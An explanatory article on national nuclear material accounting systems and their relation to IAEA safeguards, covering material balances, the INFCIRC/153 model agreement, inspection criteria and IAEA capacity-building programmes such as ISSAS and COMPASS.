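# National and Regional Systems of Nuclear Material Accounting and Their Relation to the IAEA

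## What is a national nuclear accounting system, and whom does it guard against?

A national system of nuclear material accounting is the set of laws, records and checks by which a state keeps track of the uranium, plutonium and thorium under its jurisdiction. Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to run one. The IAEA verifies that material held for peaceful use is not diverted to weapons or unknown purposes. This verification is called "safeguards", and in it IAEA inspectors check accounts that the country has drawn up itself. Official documents call the national system a "State system of accounting for and control of nuclear material", or SSAC.

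The accounts have to be precise enough to show the loss of fairly small amounts of material. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material for which one cannot exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium, it is 25 kg of the fissile isotope uranium-235 if the uranium is highly enriched (at least 20% uranium-235), and 75 kg of that isotope if it is less enriched.

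### Four actors and one shipment of fuel

The operator of a plant or reactor handles the nuclear material and writes the first record of what happens to it. A national authority sets the rules for those records, inspects the operator and deals with the IAEA on the state's behalf. Two regional inspectorates work at a level between the state and the IAEA. The European Commission runs one, Euratom safeguards, for the European Union, and the other is ABACC, the joint agency of Brazil and Argentina. The IAEA receives the reports and sends its own inspectors to the plants.

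Suppose a fuel factory in one country sells fuel assemblies, which are bundles of metal tubes filled with low-enriched uranium dioxide, to a power reactor in another. The factory's operator weighs the uranium and analyses samples of it to calculate how many grams of total uranium and of uranium-235 each batch contains. When the fuel leaves, the operator enters both figures as a decrease in the general ledger, the plant's master record, under SF, the code for an export. The operator keeps the weighing slips, laboratory results and shipping papers on file to support the entry.

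The factory's operator reports the shipment to the national authority, which passes the information to the IAEA in an inventory change report, a form with fixed fields and codes. When the fuel arrives, the reactor's operator can compare the assemblies with the shipping papers but cannot weigh the uranium sealed inside them. The operator therefore records an increase in the reactor's ledger under code RF, with the factory's figure and the letter N for "measured elsewhere". The second country's authority then reports the receipt to the IAEA. (The European Commission would send that report if the reactor were in Germany, and ABACC would if it were in Brazil.) IAEA inspectors may verify the fuel before it leaves the first country and again when it reaches the second. IAEA staff at headquarters match the two reports, and twice a year they send states the results and ask about unmatched entries.

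If the shipment had been drums of uranium powder, the receiver could have measured it again. The IAEA glossary gives the example of a drum listed at 100 kg on the shipper's papers but measured at 95 kg by the receiver. The 5 kg is a "shipper/receiver difference", and both the shipper and the receiver have to look for its cause.

Once the fuel is in the reactor, much of the accounting is done by calculation. Uranium fissions and plutonium forms inside the sealed tubes, where the operator cannot weigh either. The operator calculates both amounts from the heat the reactor has produced, then records a nuclear loss of uranium and a nuclear production of plutonium. A country that has only ever bought uranium will therefore also have plutonium in its accounts.

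Typically once a year, the operator's staff take a physical inventory, listing the material actually present and measuring or estimating its quantity. The national authority sends the IAEA the list and a balance for the period, and IAEA inspectors verify the items. The IAEA then gives the state one statement on its inspection results and another on its conclusions.

Inspectors need not measure every item. The IAEA sets the size of the sample with this formula, rounding up:

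n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, D is the number a diverter would have to empty to obtain the amount inspectors want to be able to detect, and β is the highest chance of missing all of those emptied items that the IAEA will accept. Take a store with 100 containers of 1 kg of plutonium each. A diverter must empty eight to obtain a significant quantity. Inspectors must sample 26 containers for a 90% chance of including at least one of those eight, or 9 for a 50% chance. The formula assumes that inspectors will recognise an emptied container once they measure it. If the diverter instead takes a little from many containers, a smaller sample is enough to include one of them, but inspectors need more precise instruments to detect the loss.

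### The material balance

Every account needs a boundary. A material balance area is an area, inside a plant or outside one, that meets two conditions: the operator can determine the quantity of material in each transfer into or out of it, and can establish when necessary how much is inside. At the end of each period the operator draws up a balance for the area. The result is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

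MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing physical inventory

In the full version, "receipts" covers all increases, including plutonium produced in a reactor, and "shipments" covers all decreases, including waste that the operator has measured and thrown away.

Suppose a factory that makes plutonium fuel begins the year with 120.0 kg of plutonium, receives 80.0 kg and ships 70.0 kg. According to the books, 130.0 kg should remain, but the staff find 129.2 kg.

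120.0 + 80.0 − 70.0 − 129.2 = 0.8 kg

That is a tenth of a significant quantity, and an inspector can conclude very little from the figure alone. Some of the 0.8 kg may be stuck in pipes and filters, the scales may read slightly low, a chemist's sample may not have been typical of the powder it came from, or someone may have taken the plutonium. In a store or reactor, where staff count whole items, MUF should be zero, and any other result means that something is wrong, even if only a bookkeeping mistake. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, the IAEA expects a figure other than zero, which can be negative if the staff find more material than the books show.

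Interpreting the 0.8 kg requires knowing how far measurement error alone would move that plant's balance from zero. The usual measure is the standard deviation of MUF, written σ. The IAEA publishes values, established in the 1970s from operating experience, for the relative uncertainty that different types of plant should achieve in normal operation. The table applies four of these values to the 130.0 kg in the books. This is a simplification, since a real calculation combines the errors in all four terms of the balance.

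| Type of plant | Expected uncertainty | σ for 130.0 kg | 0.8 kg in units of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 0.26 kg | 3.1 |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 0.39 kg | 2.1 |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 0.65 kg | 1.2 |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1.0% | 1.30 kg | 0.6 |

If nothing is missing and the errors follow the normal distribution, MUF falls within two σ of zero about 95% of the time and within three σ about 99.7%. Inspectors traditionally set the threshold at two or three σ, depending on how many false alarms they will accept. So a MUF of 0.8 kg is unremarkable at the plutonium fuel factory in the example, but would be borderline at a uranium fuel factory and would warrant an investigation at an enrichment plant.

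A result within the limits does not prove that no material is missing. Someone who knows the plant's measurement uncertainty can take less than that amount and pass the loss off as measurement error. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). Small thefts add up over the years, so the running total of MUF is worth checking as well as each year's figure.

Losses are even harder to detect at large plants. At 1% uncertainty, a balance over 800 kg of plutonium has a σ of 8 kg, which is one significant quantity, and a loss of that size would go undetected in a two-σ test about five times in six. The IAEA's *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material*, an article from the mid-1970s, proposed more frequent inventories and smaller balance areas, but acknowledged that both require more inspection and cost more. Inspectors can also use containment and surveillance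 (seals and cameras, for instance), which do not depend on weighing. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) describes these as important complements to accountancy, the fundamental measure of safeguards.

### Two adversaries

The design of a national accounting system depends heavily on who might divert the material. In November 1973 the IAEA convened an advisory group of experts in Tokyo to discuss what a national system must contain. According to the IAEA article, the group concluded that such a system is directed against diversion by "operators, individuals or groups within its jurisdiction". The IAEA, by contrast, looks for diversion by the state that signed the agreement.

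According to Larsen, Crawford and Gibbs in *Comparison Between Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security*, a domestic programme has to detect the removal of grams of material quickly, because the guards may still catch the thief. It therefore favours many small balance areas, each with one responsible person, so that staff can trace a loss to a particular room or process. The IAEA checks whether a state has diverted a significant quantity, so it can work with fewer and larger areas, perhaps one for a whole site. Larsen and colleagues put its detection time in months, which is a little imprecise because it suits spent reactor fuel but not plutonium metal. The IAEA estimates that a state would need one to three months to turn the plutonium in spent fuel into metal parts for a bomb, but seven to ten days if the plutonium is already in metal form.

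Larsen and colleagues also use the labels differently from the Tokyo group. For them, the national system that reports to the IAEA guards against the state itself, and a separate security programme guards against criminals and terrorists. Some of this is only a matter of wording, but it carries a practical warning that a country can keep accounts that satisfy the IAEA and still fail to notice a theft. They think the reverse is much less of a problem, because a good domestic programme supplies most of what the reports require. They argue from general principles and give no case histories, but the arithmetic supports them, at least for plants that handle powders and liquids. A yearly balance with a σ of 0.65 kg will not reveal the loss of a few grams.

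A national accounting system cannot be relied on to detect diversion by its own government, because even a competent national authority answers to that government. A government that wanted to take plutonium from one of its own plants could order the operator to understate a receipt and the national authority to forward the same false number. The ledger and the report would then agree, so comparing them would reveal nothing. The government could also borrow material from another plant during an inspection or replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, both of which the IAEA lists among the known methods of concealment. A dishonest employee would find most of this very difficult. Detecting this kind of deception requires inspectors who do not answer to the government and who make their own measurements.

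This is why even a very thorough national system does not relieve the IAEA of its task. The IAEA article distinguished two levels of thoroughness. At level I, the authority checks that operators can account for their material. At level II, it continuously verifies that they have done so, which is close to what the IAEA does. Level II might justify fewer IAEA inspections, but the responsibility for detecting a diversion by the state remained with the IAEA alone and "cannot be transferred".

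The IAEA cannot replace the national authority, because it does not license plants and cannot prosecute anyone. When the material accounts do not balance, the IAEA has to reach a judgement about the state, while someone inside the country has to find the material and bring it back under control. The IAEA would also have little to verify if nobody in the country kept accounts.

Accounting establishes how much nuclear material a plant holds and whether any is missing, while physical protection uses guards, fences, locks and similar measures to keep people from taking it. The IAEA verifies the accounts and publishes recommendations on protection, but the state is responsible for providing it.

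### The agreements

Even a precise material balance covers only the material that someone has recorded. The agreements a state has signed determine what the IAEA may do beyond checking those records.

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, including any material it has failed to declare. States without nuclear weapons conclude such agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty or under regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons. If a state has very little nuclear material, an extra protocol can suspend most of the detailed procedures. The five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises instead have "voluntary offer" agreements, under which they offer civilian plants and material of their choice and the IAEA may choose which of these to safeguard. An older type, the item-specific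 agreement, covers only the listed material, plants or equipment.

The Additional Protocol is a supplement that gives the IAEA more information and access to more places, mainly so it can look for undeclared activities. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the model text in 1997, after inspectors learned in the early 1990s that some states with comprehensive agreements had undeclared material at undeclared sites.

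If a state has both instruments in force, the IAEA may in time draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state, declared or not, has remained in peaceful activities. It must first evaluate everything it knows about the state and find no sign of diversion from declared stocks, misuse of declared plants, or undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

By 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 138 had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, according to the IAEA's report to its General Conference. In a 2026 statement to the Board of Governors, the EU counted 75 states with the broader conclusion and 63 still being evaluated for it. Until a state's evaluation is complete, the IAEA can vouch only for the material that the state has declared. In its results for 2024, the IAEA counted 61 states that had both instruments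 but whose evaluations were not complete.

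## What does a safeguards agreement require of the state, and how far may the IAEA rely on it?

Comprehensive safeguards agreements follow a model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), known as INFCIRC/153. A Safeguards Committee worked out its contents in 1970, and the IAEA's Board of Governors asked the Director General to use the text as the basis for negotiating with the Non-Proliferation Treaty's non-nuclear-weapon states. Nearly every paragraph opens with "The Agreement should provide", so a state's obligations come from the agreement it signs rather than from the model. Details for individual plants go into "subsidiary arrangements", which the state and the IAEA can change without amending the agreement.

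According to the mid-1970s IAEA article on accounting systems, the basic idea was for a national organisation in each state to lay the foundations for international safeguards as far as possible. The model agreement is fairly exact about what the state must do, but much less exact about how far the IAEA may rely on the result.

### The duty to keep accounts

Paragraph 7 requires the state to set up and maintain a national accounting system for all nuclear material under the agreement, and the IAEA to verify that system's "findings". The IAEA's verification must include independent measurements and observations, and must take "due account of the technical effectiveness" of the state's system. So the IAEA starts with the state's figure, for example that a factory holds 129.2 kg of plutonium, and tests whether it is correct.

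Paragraph 32 sets out what the system should contain. Material balance areas are its basis, and the state must provide, where appropriate, for eight elements:

- (a) a system for measuring material received, produced, shipped, lost or otherwise removed, and the stock on hand;
- (b) an evaluation of how precise and accurate those measurements are;
- (c) procedures for identifying and reviewing shipper/receiver differences;
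- (d) procedures for taking a physical inventory;
- (e) procedures for evaluating build-ups of unmeasured stock (powder in pipes, for instance) and unmeasured losses;
- (f) records and reports showing the stock in each area and every change to it;
- (g) provisions to ensure that the accounting procedures are working correctly;
- (h) procedures for reporting to the IAEA.

A state that has only reactors and stores needs fewer of these. Inspectors verify fuel assemblies by counting them, so nobody has to report a measurement uncertainty. Even if a state has so little material that a protocol suspends most of the detailed procedures, it must keep a working system.

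None of the eight elements obliges the state to send its own inspectors into a plant or to repeat the operator's measurements. A government could satisfy element (a) by ordering the operator to weigh the material, and element (g) by auditing the operator's paperwork. *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (IAEA, 2016) also treats a national inspectorate as optional. The authority must check that the operator's information is correct and complete before forwarding it. If the authority has inspectors, it may include their conclusions in its reports. The IAEA's standard subsidiary arrangements require the state to disclose which of its bodies have regulatory power, carry out audits or make independent measurements, so that the IAEA knows how much the state has checked the figures it reports.

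### Records and reports

For each material balance area, the state must arrange for records from which the book inventory can be calculated at any time. Operators must keep these records for at least five years. They include the accounts, operating records such as calibration data for tanks and instruments, and a description of how staff took each inventory. The measurements must meet the latest international standards or be equivalent in quality.

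The IAEA model then sets deadlines for what the state sends to the IAEA.

| What the state sends | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Design information on a new plant | As early as possible before nuclear material enters it |
| Initial report on all material | 30 days after the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force |
| Inventory change report | 30 days after the end of the month in which the change occurred or the operator established it |
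| Material balance report, with a list of every batch | 30 days after the physical inventory |
| Notice of an export above one effective kilogram | Normally two weeks before staff prepare the material for shipping |
| Notice of an import above one effective kilogram | As early as possible, and no later than the day the state takes responsibility for it |
| Special report | Without delay |

An "effective kilogram" is a unit that counts material more heavily the closer it is to weapons use. For plutonium, it equals an ordinary kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, expressed as a decimal fraction, so a tonne of uranium at 4% counts as 1.6 effective kilograms.

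The state must send the IAEA a special report if it believes that it has, or may have, lost more nuclear material than a limit agreed in the subsidiary arrangements. It must also send one if the containment around the material has changed unexpectedly, enough that someone could remove material without permission. The IAEA can ask the state to clarify any report.

Monthly reporting is too slow to detect a diversion in time. If an operator ships plutonium on 1 March, the state need not send the inventory change report until 30 April, 60 days later. A state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days. Even punctual, honest reports would therefore not be enough for such material, and the IAEA also needs inspectors, seals or cameras at the plant.

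### How the state's system affects inspections

The model agreement limits routine inspections. A plant that neither holds nor handles more than five effective kilograms a year receives at most one a year. For larger plants the limit is set in person-days, each of which is one inspector's presence at a plant for up to one day. Each reactor or sealed store adds 50 person-days to the state's annual maximum. For a plant that processes plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, the maximum rises with the quantity of material and is never below 450 person-days.

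Within these limits, paragraph 81 lists the criteria for deciding how many inspections actually take place, how long they last and how thorough they are. Several concern the material and the state's nuclear industry, such as whether plutonium is in powder form or sealed in countable items, and how far the state trades material with others. Paragraph 81(b) concerns the effectiveness of the state's accounting system, including:

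- how far plant operators are functionally independent of the system;
- how far the state has put the measures in paragraph 32 into effect;
- how promptly it reports;
- how well its reports agree with the IAEA's independent verification;
- how large the material unaccounted for is, and how accurately it is known, as verified by the IAEA.

The model does not separately define "technical effectiveness", so this list is the best guide to its legal meaning. That meaning is narrow and excludes a government's reputation and its record on disarmament. In the 1970s the IAEA also judged a national system by whether it met the technical objective that the subsidiary arrangements set for each plant.

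Keeping nuclear material accounts independent of plant operators is a problem where the government runs the plants. The 1970s article recommended that such states clearly separate responsibility for running a plant from responsibility for its accounts.

Under the criteria, a state also cannot earn lighter inspection just by describing its system well. The IAEA cannot tell whether the state's reports agree with its own verification, or assess the material unaccounted for, until it has verified something. It therefore has to do some independent work before it can decide how much more is needed.

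### "Full use" and "independent"

Paragraph 31 requires the IAEA to make "full use" of the state's system and to "avoid unnecessary duplication" of the state's accounting and control activities. This is in tension with paragraph 7. A state with a capable inspectorate could cite paragraph 31 to argue that a second measurement of the same container is unnecessary, while the IAEA could cite paragraph 7 to justify it. The model does not define when duplication is "unnecessary" or give a formula for how much of the work the IAEA may leave to the state.

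The IAEA has settled on the reading that it may save effort by using national inspectors' work but may not adopt their conclusions. In its 2016 guidance, it interprets paragraph 7 as requiring it to reach conclusions independently, and paragraph 31 as requiring it to avoid duplication while keeping the ability to measure for itself. *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (IAEA, 2013), a report to the Board of Governors, lists as a safeguards principle that conclusions rest on the "own findings" of the Secretariat, the IAEA's staff.

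The guidance gives random sampling of a national inspectorate's findings as one way to do this. Suppose national inspectors have measured all 100 containers in a plutonium store. The IAEA can use their list and time its visit so that the operator opens the store only once. But it should choose for itself which containers to measure again, and only after the national inspectors have recorded their results in writing. If the state could influence the choice, a government that had emptied eight containers would make sure that the IAEA chose only from the other 92. The IAEA also needs instruments that it controls or has checked, because random sampling does not protect against false readings.

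Paragraph 19 also supports independent verification by the IAEA. It allows the Board of Governors to act if it finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place, even if it does not find that the state diverted anything. The Board must consider how much assurance safeguards have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, but it can then report the matter to the United Nations Security Council. A state that supplied excellent national data but prevented the IAEA from making its own measurements would still risk such a finding.

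### Level I and level II assurance

In the 1970s the IAEA tried to define how good a national system had to be to qualify for lighter inspection. Most national systems offered only level I assurance, which meant checking that operators could account for their material, though some also checked operators' performance from time to time. Level II assurance meant continuous verification by a state or group of states. Because this resembled the IAEA's own work, special arrangements were needed to coordinate the two sets of inspections.

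The IAEA would reward a state at level II by verifying physical inventories less often than the national inspectors did. The Board had also accepted that the IAEA could aim to detect only a larger loss in such a state. The article calls this amount the "significant quantity" and treats it as partly negotiable, whereas the term now refers to fixed values such as 8 kg of plutonium.

The article does not specify how much larger the amount could be, but a made-up case illustrates the possible effect. For the earlier example of a store with 100 containers of 1 kg of plutonium each, the IAEA's sampling formula requires measuring 26 containers for a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg, and 14 for a loss of 16 kg. (The formula is approximate, and an exact calculation gives 25 and 13.) Using the larger amount would save the IAEA nearly half its measurements, but if someone emptied just eight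 containers, its chance of detecting the loss would fall to about 70%.

To qualify, the state had to verify its operators independently, and well enough to detect smaller losses, and detect them sooner, than the IAEA's own standards required. IAEA inspectors would watch the national inspectors at work where possible and make measurements of their own. If the state's performance slipped, the IAEA could increase its inspections until they matched those in a level I state.

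The article acknowledges that nobody had quantified how a stricter national system would improve the IAEA's own findings. This was a serious gap, because even continuous national inspection is weak evidence that the government itself has not diverted material. A large inspectorate does make deception by the government harder, because more people must keep quiet and more records must agree. But it is hard to see how anyone could convert that difficulty into an extra 8 kg of nuclear material that the IAEA may fail to detect.

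The case for relying on level II is stronger when several governments share an inspectorate, because no single government controls it. Euratom was the obvious candidate, and the IAEA later agreed with Euratom on a rule of "one job, one person", under which an inspector from either body does a task once for both.

### What more frequent balances can detect

Level II states were expected to take physical inventories more often than the IAEA verified them, because of measurement error. According to the article, a national system could not reliably detect a loss smaller than two standard deviations (2σ) of that error. If this limit was above 8 kg of plutonium, the only remedies at the time were more frequent inventories and smaller material balance areas.

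If a plant processes 1,600 kg of plutonium a year and its measurement error has a σ of 0.5% of throughput, a single yearly balance has a σ of 8 kg and a two-σ limit of 16 kg, twice the amount needed for a bomb. A quarterly balance covers 400 kg, so its σ is 2 kg and its two-σ limit is 4 kg.

| | One balance of 1,600 kg | Four balances of 400 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Two-σ limit | 16 kg | 4 kg |
| Chance of an alarm if 8 kg disappears at once | 16% | 98% |
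| Chance of an alarm if 2 kg disappears every quarter | 16% | 16% |
| Longest wait until the next inventory | 12 months | 3 months |

Quarterly balances detect a sudden loss much better than annual ones. An 8 kg theft that would probably pass as measurement error in an annual balance is twice the limit in a quarterly one. The alarm also comes sooner, although three months is still far too long if the plutonium is in metal form.

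Quarterly balances do not help against a thief who takes 2 kg every quarter. If error is strictly proportional to throughput, as assumed here, the errors in the four quarters must be identical, since four errors of 2 kg add up to 8 kg only if none of them cancel. A scale that reads slightly wrong all year would have this effect. If its error hides the theft in the first quarter, it will also hide it in the other three, so four balances are no more likely to raise an alarm than one.

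If the errors are instead independent from one quarter to the next, they partly cancel over the year, and the yearly σ is 4 kg rather than 8 kg. The chance that at least one quarterly balance raises an alarm is about 50%. A single yearly balance, now with a limit of 8 kg, is equally likely to raise one and causes fewer false alarms. Splitting the year does not help detect a steady loss in either case. A more patient thief could take 1 kg a quarter and have 8 kg after two years.

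Smaller balance areas help staff locate a loss. If the plant has four separate production lines of 400 kg each, a yearly balance for each line also has a limit of 4 kg, and an alarm shows which line lost the material. Staff would still have to wait until the end of the year for the alarm.

Real plants gain somewhat less from a shorter period than this example suggests, because a balance also includes errors in measuring the opening and closing stock, which do not shrink with the period. The best protection against a faulty scale is to check it, and paragraph 74 of the model gives IAEA inspectors the right to verify that the operator's instruments work and are correctly calibrated.

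### State-level approaches

The IAEA no longer divides national systems into level I and level II when it explains how it decides on inspections. For many years it relied on "safeguards criteria", developed in the late 1980s, which set the frequency and intensity of inspections mainly by type of plant and material. In 2001 it began to introduce "state-level approaches", internal plans for individual countries. For each plan, its staff work out every technically plausible way the state could acquire material for a weapon, decide what they would need to detect along each path, and select measures to detect it. In its report for 2019, the IAEA (2020) said it had developed such approaches for 131 states with comprehensive agreements, which held 97% of the safeguarded material in all states with agreements of that type.

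The quality of the national system is one of six factors that the IAEA considers. *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (IAEA, 2014) bases this factor on paragraph 7 and gives four examples of what staff look at:

- whether the national or regional authority conducts its own inspections or audits;
- whether plants have quality assurance for their accounts that meets international standards;
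- whether the reported data meet international target values for measurement uncertainty;
- whether the authority has its own verification equipment and uses it.

An authority with its own inspectors and instruments is fairly close to level II. Its work may allow joint inspections or let the IAEA use national inspection data. An Indonesian paper, *The Role of SSAC in Integrated Safeguards*, describes a similar three-step progression, in which a state creates the conditions for cooperation, then carries out joint activities with the IAEA, and finally conducts inspections through its national system.

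Under level II, the IAEA could accept a larger undetected loss in a state with a good national system. According to the 2014 IAEA document, the system's capabilities now affect how the IAEA carries out its activities and evaluates the results, while the objectives depend on the type of agreement and the state's nuclear industry. A capable authority can therefore save the IAEA some work without changing what the IAEA is trying to detect. This seems sounder, since the government under suspicion also controls the national inspectors.

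The largest reductions now depend on the broader conclusion. In its 2013 report, the IAEA explained that it need not pursue every objective each year in states with this conclusion. In other states with comprehensive agreements, the older safeguards criteria remained the main basis for inspections at declared plants. Because the broader conclusion requires an Additional Protocol, a state that refuses one cannot obtain these reductions, however good its national inspectorate is.

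## How well do national authorities perform, and how does the IAEA help weak ones?

The IAEA assesses how well national authorities perform because their performance affects how it inspects, but it publishes little of what it finds. Outsiders can learn what goes wrong in national systems, but not how often, and rarely in which countries.

### What the IAEA makes public

Each year the IAEA's staff submit a Safeguards Implementation Report to the Board of Governors. The public normally sees only the Safeguards Statement and a background section. Australia asked for the release of both for 2025 in its June 2026 statement, *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026).

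The background section of the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* lists four areas in which some authorities have problems:

- supplying safeguards information to the IAEA;
- giving inspectors access to plants and other places;
- the technical effectiveness of the national accounting system;
- cooperation and practical support for the IAEA's verification work.

Some states have never set up a national accounting system, although their agreements require one. Others have an authority that lacks the necessary legal powers, independence from operators, resources or technical ability.

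The same gap in reporting can have different causes. Suppose a university imports a few kilograms of uranium and the exporting country reports the shipment, but the IAEA never receives a matching report from the importing country. The importing country may have no law requiring the university to declare the uranium, in which case it needs legislation. Or it may have an adequate law but only one official to apply it, who was never trained to fill in the form, in which case it needs more trained staff.

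The IAEA does not publish the number of weak authorities or name the states concerned, although the same document names 21 states with an outdated small quantities protocol, the supplement that suspends most procedures for states with very little nuclear material. The IAEA's summary of its results for 2024 does not give the number of weak authorities either.

The IAEA reached its conclusions for 2023 despite weak national authorities, but it says that dealing with their problems took extra money and effort. Because its conclusions rest on its own findings, it can make up for some poor national work by doing more itself. This is expensive, and the IAEA says its budget has not kept pace with the amount of material and the number of plants under safeguards.

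### Independence from the operator

Independence is probably the hardest quality for outsiders to give a weak national authority. The IAEA can train the authority's officials and foreign governments can donate detectors, but only the state can decide who those officials work for.

If a country's atomic energy commission owns its only research reactor and also serves as the safeguards authority, the same director may oversee both the physicist who calculates how much plutonium the fuel contains and the colleague who checks the figure and sends it to the IAEA. If a fuel assembly goes missing, that director must report the loss without delay, but will also have to answer for it. Even an honest director might wait a few weeks in the hope that the assembly turns up.

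A separate authority removes this conflict, but a small country may struggle to staff one. The people who know how to measure uranium mostly work at the reactor, and moving two of them to a new office could leave the reactor short of expertise. The model agreement makes some allowance for this, since operators can be "functionally independent" of the accounting system to different degrees and complete separation is not required. A safeguards office inside the commission could have its own budget, the legal right to enter the reactor building, and a head who reports to a minister instead of the director. Such an office would be less convincing than a separate regulator, but much better than the arrangement in the example.

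Even a fully separate regulator answers to the government, so its independence protects only against mistakes, cover-ups and theft inside a plant.

### An advisory mission, step by step

A state can request a peer review of its system through the IAEA Safeguards and SSAC Advisory Service (ISSAS), which began in 2004. Under the service's guidelines, every state with a safeguards agreement is eligible, including those with no significant nuclear activities (IAEA, 2021).

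The government formally requests a mission, and the head of the IAEA's safeguards department must approve the request. Preparation takes six to nine months, and the IAEA encourages states to ask a year ahead. An IAEA coordinator makes the arrangements and chooses a team leader together with the head of the IAEA's safeguards training section. The team includes IAEA staff and outside experts. The state and the IAEA agree on the mission's scope, which depends on the type of agreement, the nuclear material in the country and the size of its nuclear industry. A state can ask the team to look at nuclear security too, which may save money if the country has very little material.

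Before the visit, the state describes its system in a document called the advance reference material, which has a standard structure. The team reviews this document and then discusses it with officials during the mission, which lasts three to seven working days.

The review has two modules. Module 1 deals with the national level:

- laws and regulations;
- accounting and reporting;
- import and export controls;
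- the system for managing safeguards information;
- national inspections and help for IAEA inspectors;
- staff, recruitment and training.

Module 2 covers plants and smaller users of nuclear material. The team checks whether they have put the accounting system into operation and whether they are equipped to receive IAEA inspectors. For each topic, the guidelines list the conditions the state should demonstrate, the relevant documents and some sample questions. The team can also compare the country's rules with a model regulation.

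An ISSAS team evaluates the system for accounting for nuclear material. The IAEA stresses that the mission "is not a safeguards inspection", in which inspectors go to a plant to verify the material itself. The evaluation rests on the team members' combined expertise, so it depends a good deal on who they are. A visit of a few days can establish that an authority has a written procedure for checking inventories, but it is much less likely to reveal whether officials follow the procedure at other times.

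Afterwards the state receives a report with recommendations, suggestions and any good practices the team noticed. The state can use the report to draw up an action plan, and the IAEA and other donors can use it to target their assistance at the gaps. The guidelines also provide for a follow-up mission.

Few states have used the service. From 2004 to the publication of the guidelines in October 2021, the IAEA carried out 24 missions in 23 countries, or fewer than three every two years. Those countries are about one in eight of the states with safeguards agreements. If the total includes follow-up missions, there was at most one, because only one country can have hosted a second mission.

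The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), which covers July 2024 to June 2025, mentions two more missions, to Bolivia and Cameroon. It does not give a new running total or the teams' findings. Without published findings, the service is hard to judge, although confidentiality may be why some governments are willing to invite a team.

### COMPASS and training

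An advisory mission tells a state what to fix, but a country with only two safeguards officials may be unable to act on the advice. In 2020 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, launched the IAEA Comprehensive Capacity-Building Initiative for SSACs and SRAs (COMPASS), which offers longer and more practical help. (An SRA, or state or regional authority, is the body that deals with the IAEA on safeguards.) The IAEA said the programme's purpose was to support the national accounting systems on which states' reports depend.

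Seven states took part in a two-year pilot phase, which ended in 2023. They carried out 96 activities with the IAEA, such as technical visits and training events. Governments that support the IAEA's safeguards work helped with 28 of these.

A new COMPASS cycle began in January 2024 with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA delivered 20 activities, including two joint reviews of safeguards regulations, two national training courses and a mock inspection. It uses ISSAS missions to assess what each COMPASS state needs. The European Commission and 17 countries support the work, including Russia, the United States and Japan, which has one of the strongest national authorities.

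A state might want this help when its safeguards duties grow, as Bolivia's did in 2024. Until then, Bolivia had a small quantities protocol with the original 1974 wording, so it did not owe the IAEA even an initial report on its nuclear material. When it rescinded the protocol, the procedures that the protocol had suspended took effect, and its national authority took on many more duties just as the COMPASS cycle was beginning.

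It is difficult to say whether COMPASS works, because the IAEA's public accounts of the programme give numbers of activities and partners rather than results. The pilot averaged about 14 activities per state, a serious effort for a small authority, but this does not show whether reports improved afterwards. Better evidence would be fewer late reports or unmatched entries, or a new regulation in force. The IAEA must already have much of this information, since it receives the reports and matches the entries itself. It could publish combined before-and-after figures for the seven pilot states without embarrassing any one of them.

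Ordinary training reaches many more countries, but is much less intensive. In the same year to June 2025, the IAEA held over 20 training events and trained more than 358 experts from 147 states. That is an average of two to three people per state, so a country may lose half of its newly trained staff if one person changes jobs. A nine-month traineeship for young professionals is more intensive, but it had only eight places in 2024, for people from countries including Namibia, Rwanda and Togo. It has trained 191 people from 75 states since 1983.

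Some of the help is better software. By June 2025, 127 states, the European Commission and ABACC had joined the State Declarations Portal, a secure website for sending reports to the IAEA and receiving its replies. The IAEA still receives some declarations on paper, and its staff have begun using document-processing software to reduce typing.

Other organisations also run training. IAEA experts took part in 18 events sponsored by a United States Department of Energy programme, and in regional events held by Finland's nuclear regulator and the African Commission on Nuclear Energy.

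### Who asks for help?

A state must have an accounting system, but it does not have to accept help in building one. This is a weakness, because the worst authorities may be the least able to ask for it. Someone has to persuade a minister to request a mission and then write the advance material, and a country without a functioning authority may have nobody to do either.

The IAEA uses an internal data-collection tool, the "state questionnaire", to help assess national authorities and identify where it could assist. It can therefore suggest a mission to a weak authority without waiting for a request, but the government still has to agree.

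The four current COMPASS states were already fairly cooperative. According to the IAEA's lists for 2023, all four had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, while 45 other states had a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol in force. Bangladesh and Ghana also had the broader conclusion.

This does not show that the IAEA chose badly. The broader conclusion concerns what a state has done with its nuclear material, and a state can receive it even if a few overworked officials keep its accounts. Four countries are also too few to show a general pattern. But the list is not evidence that intensive help is reaching the states that cooperate least.

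Some governments have more reason than others to ask the IAEA for help. A state with several plants might hope that a better accounting system would lead to lighter inspection, but a state with one small reactor has less to gain because the model agreement already limits routine inspections of the smallest plants to one a year. This limit also makes it hard for the IAEA to respond to poor accounts by sending inspectors more often.

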